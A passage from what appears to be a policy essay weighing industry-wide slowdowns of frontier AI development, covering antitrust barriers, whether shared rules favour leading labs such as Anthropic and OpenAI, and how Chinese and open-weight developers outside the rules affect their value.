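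The contributors disagreed about how well existing law would handle the problem. One thought the usual case-by-case analysis could deal with legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous, and the Court rejected that defense. The ruling makes it hard for labs to justify a joint slowdown by its benefits to public safety.

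A third contributor argued that the best policy was regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. A law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the labs could all wait without making an agreement with each other.

### Whether shared rules protect the leaders

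Critics object that shared rules benefit established companies. These companies can afford auditors and security teams more easily than small competitors can, and a slower race gives challengers less chance to overtake them. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Some skeptics quoted by Scientific American saw Anthropic's June call for a pause as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing toward it. Days earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public at a reported valuation approaching $1 trillion.

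Whatever Anthropic's motive, a rule that benefits it could also make everyone safer, and lawmakers can reduce the burden on newcomers by applying the rule only to the largest developers, as California does. Still, a company that gains from a rule is a poor judge of where to set it. Karpf himself wants regulation. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws change what companies find profitable. If he is right, the replacement argument wrongly relies on rivals' current incentives staying fixed.

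How much the leaders gain also depends on the kind of rule. A cap on capability hurts the leader most because it lets challengers catch up, while a limit on the speed of progress preserves its lead. Suppose the leading lab's model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a challenger's scores 80, and each improves by 5 points a month. Under a cap of 110, the leader has to stop after two months, and the challenger draws level after six. Under a speed limit that halves both labs' progress, the gap stays at 20 points, and the challenger needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present level.

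Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast labs advance, while OpenAI's proposed limits are closer to a cap on how far they can go. But OpenAI would let a lab pass a limit once it had shown sufficient safeguards, and the richest labs could probably do that first. The leading labs would then regain their advantage, unless an independent body set the standard and helped smaller developers meet it. A standard that the leading labs wrote together would be much harder to defend against Karpf's criticism or an antitrust suit.

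### Developers outside the rules

An American law or agreement would not cover developers elsewhere, most importantly Chinese labs. Amodei thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. But he also estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, if every American lab slowed down and Chinese labs didn't, China would catch up before the extra year was over.

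That is probably why Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, together with continued export controls on the chips Chinese labs need. In his November essay, he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments that report accidents to each other may find it easier to agree on limits later, though a hotline doesn't itself slow anyone down.

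The lead might last longer than a simple calculation suggests. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so Chinese labs' progress could slow if American labs released fewer powerful ones. Moonshot also removed hacking material from the training of its latest open model, which shows that a Chinese lab will sometimes hold back without any agreement. Neither effect is certain enough for an American lab to rely on.

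Open-weight models make the problem harder, because one developer not bound by the rules can supply users in places where they apply. Congress could stop American cloud companies from offering a dangerous Chinese model, which would keep it out of most ordinary businesses, but criminals could still download it. Once an open model had caught up with the closed labs' models, shared rules among those labs would do less to prevent misuse, but they would still reduce the risk of accidents inside the labs that followed them.
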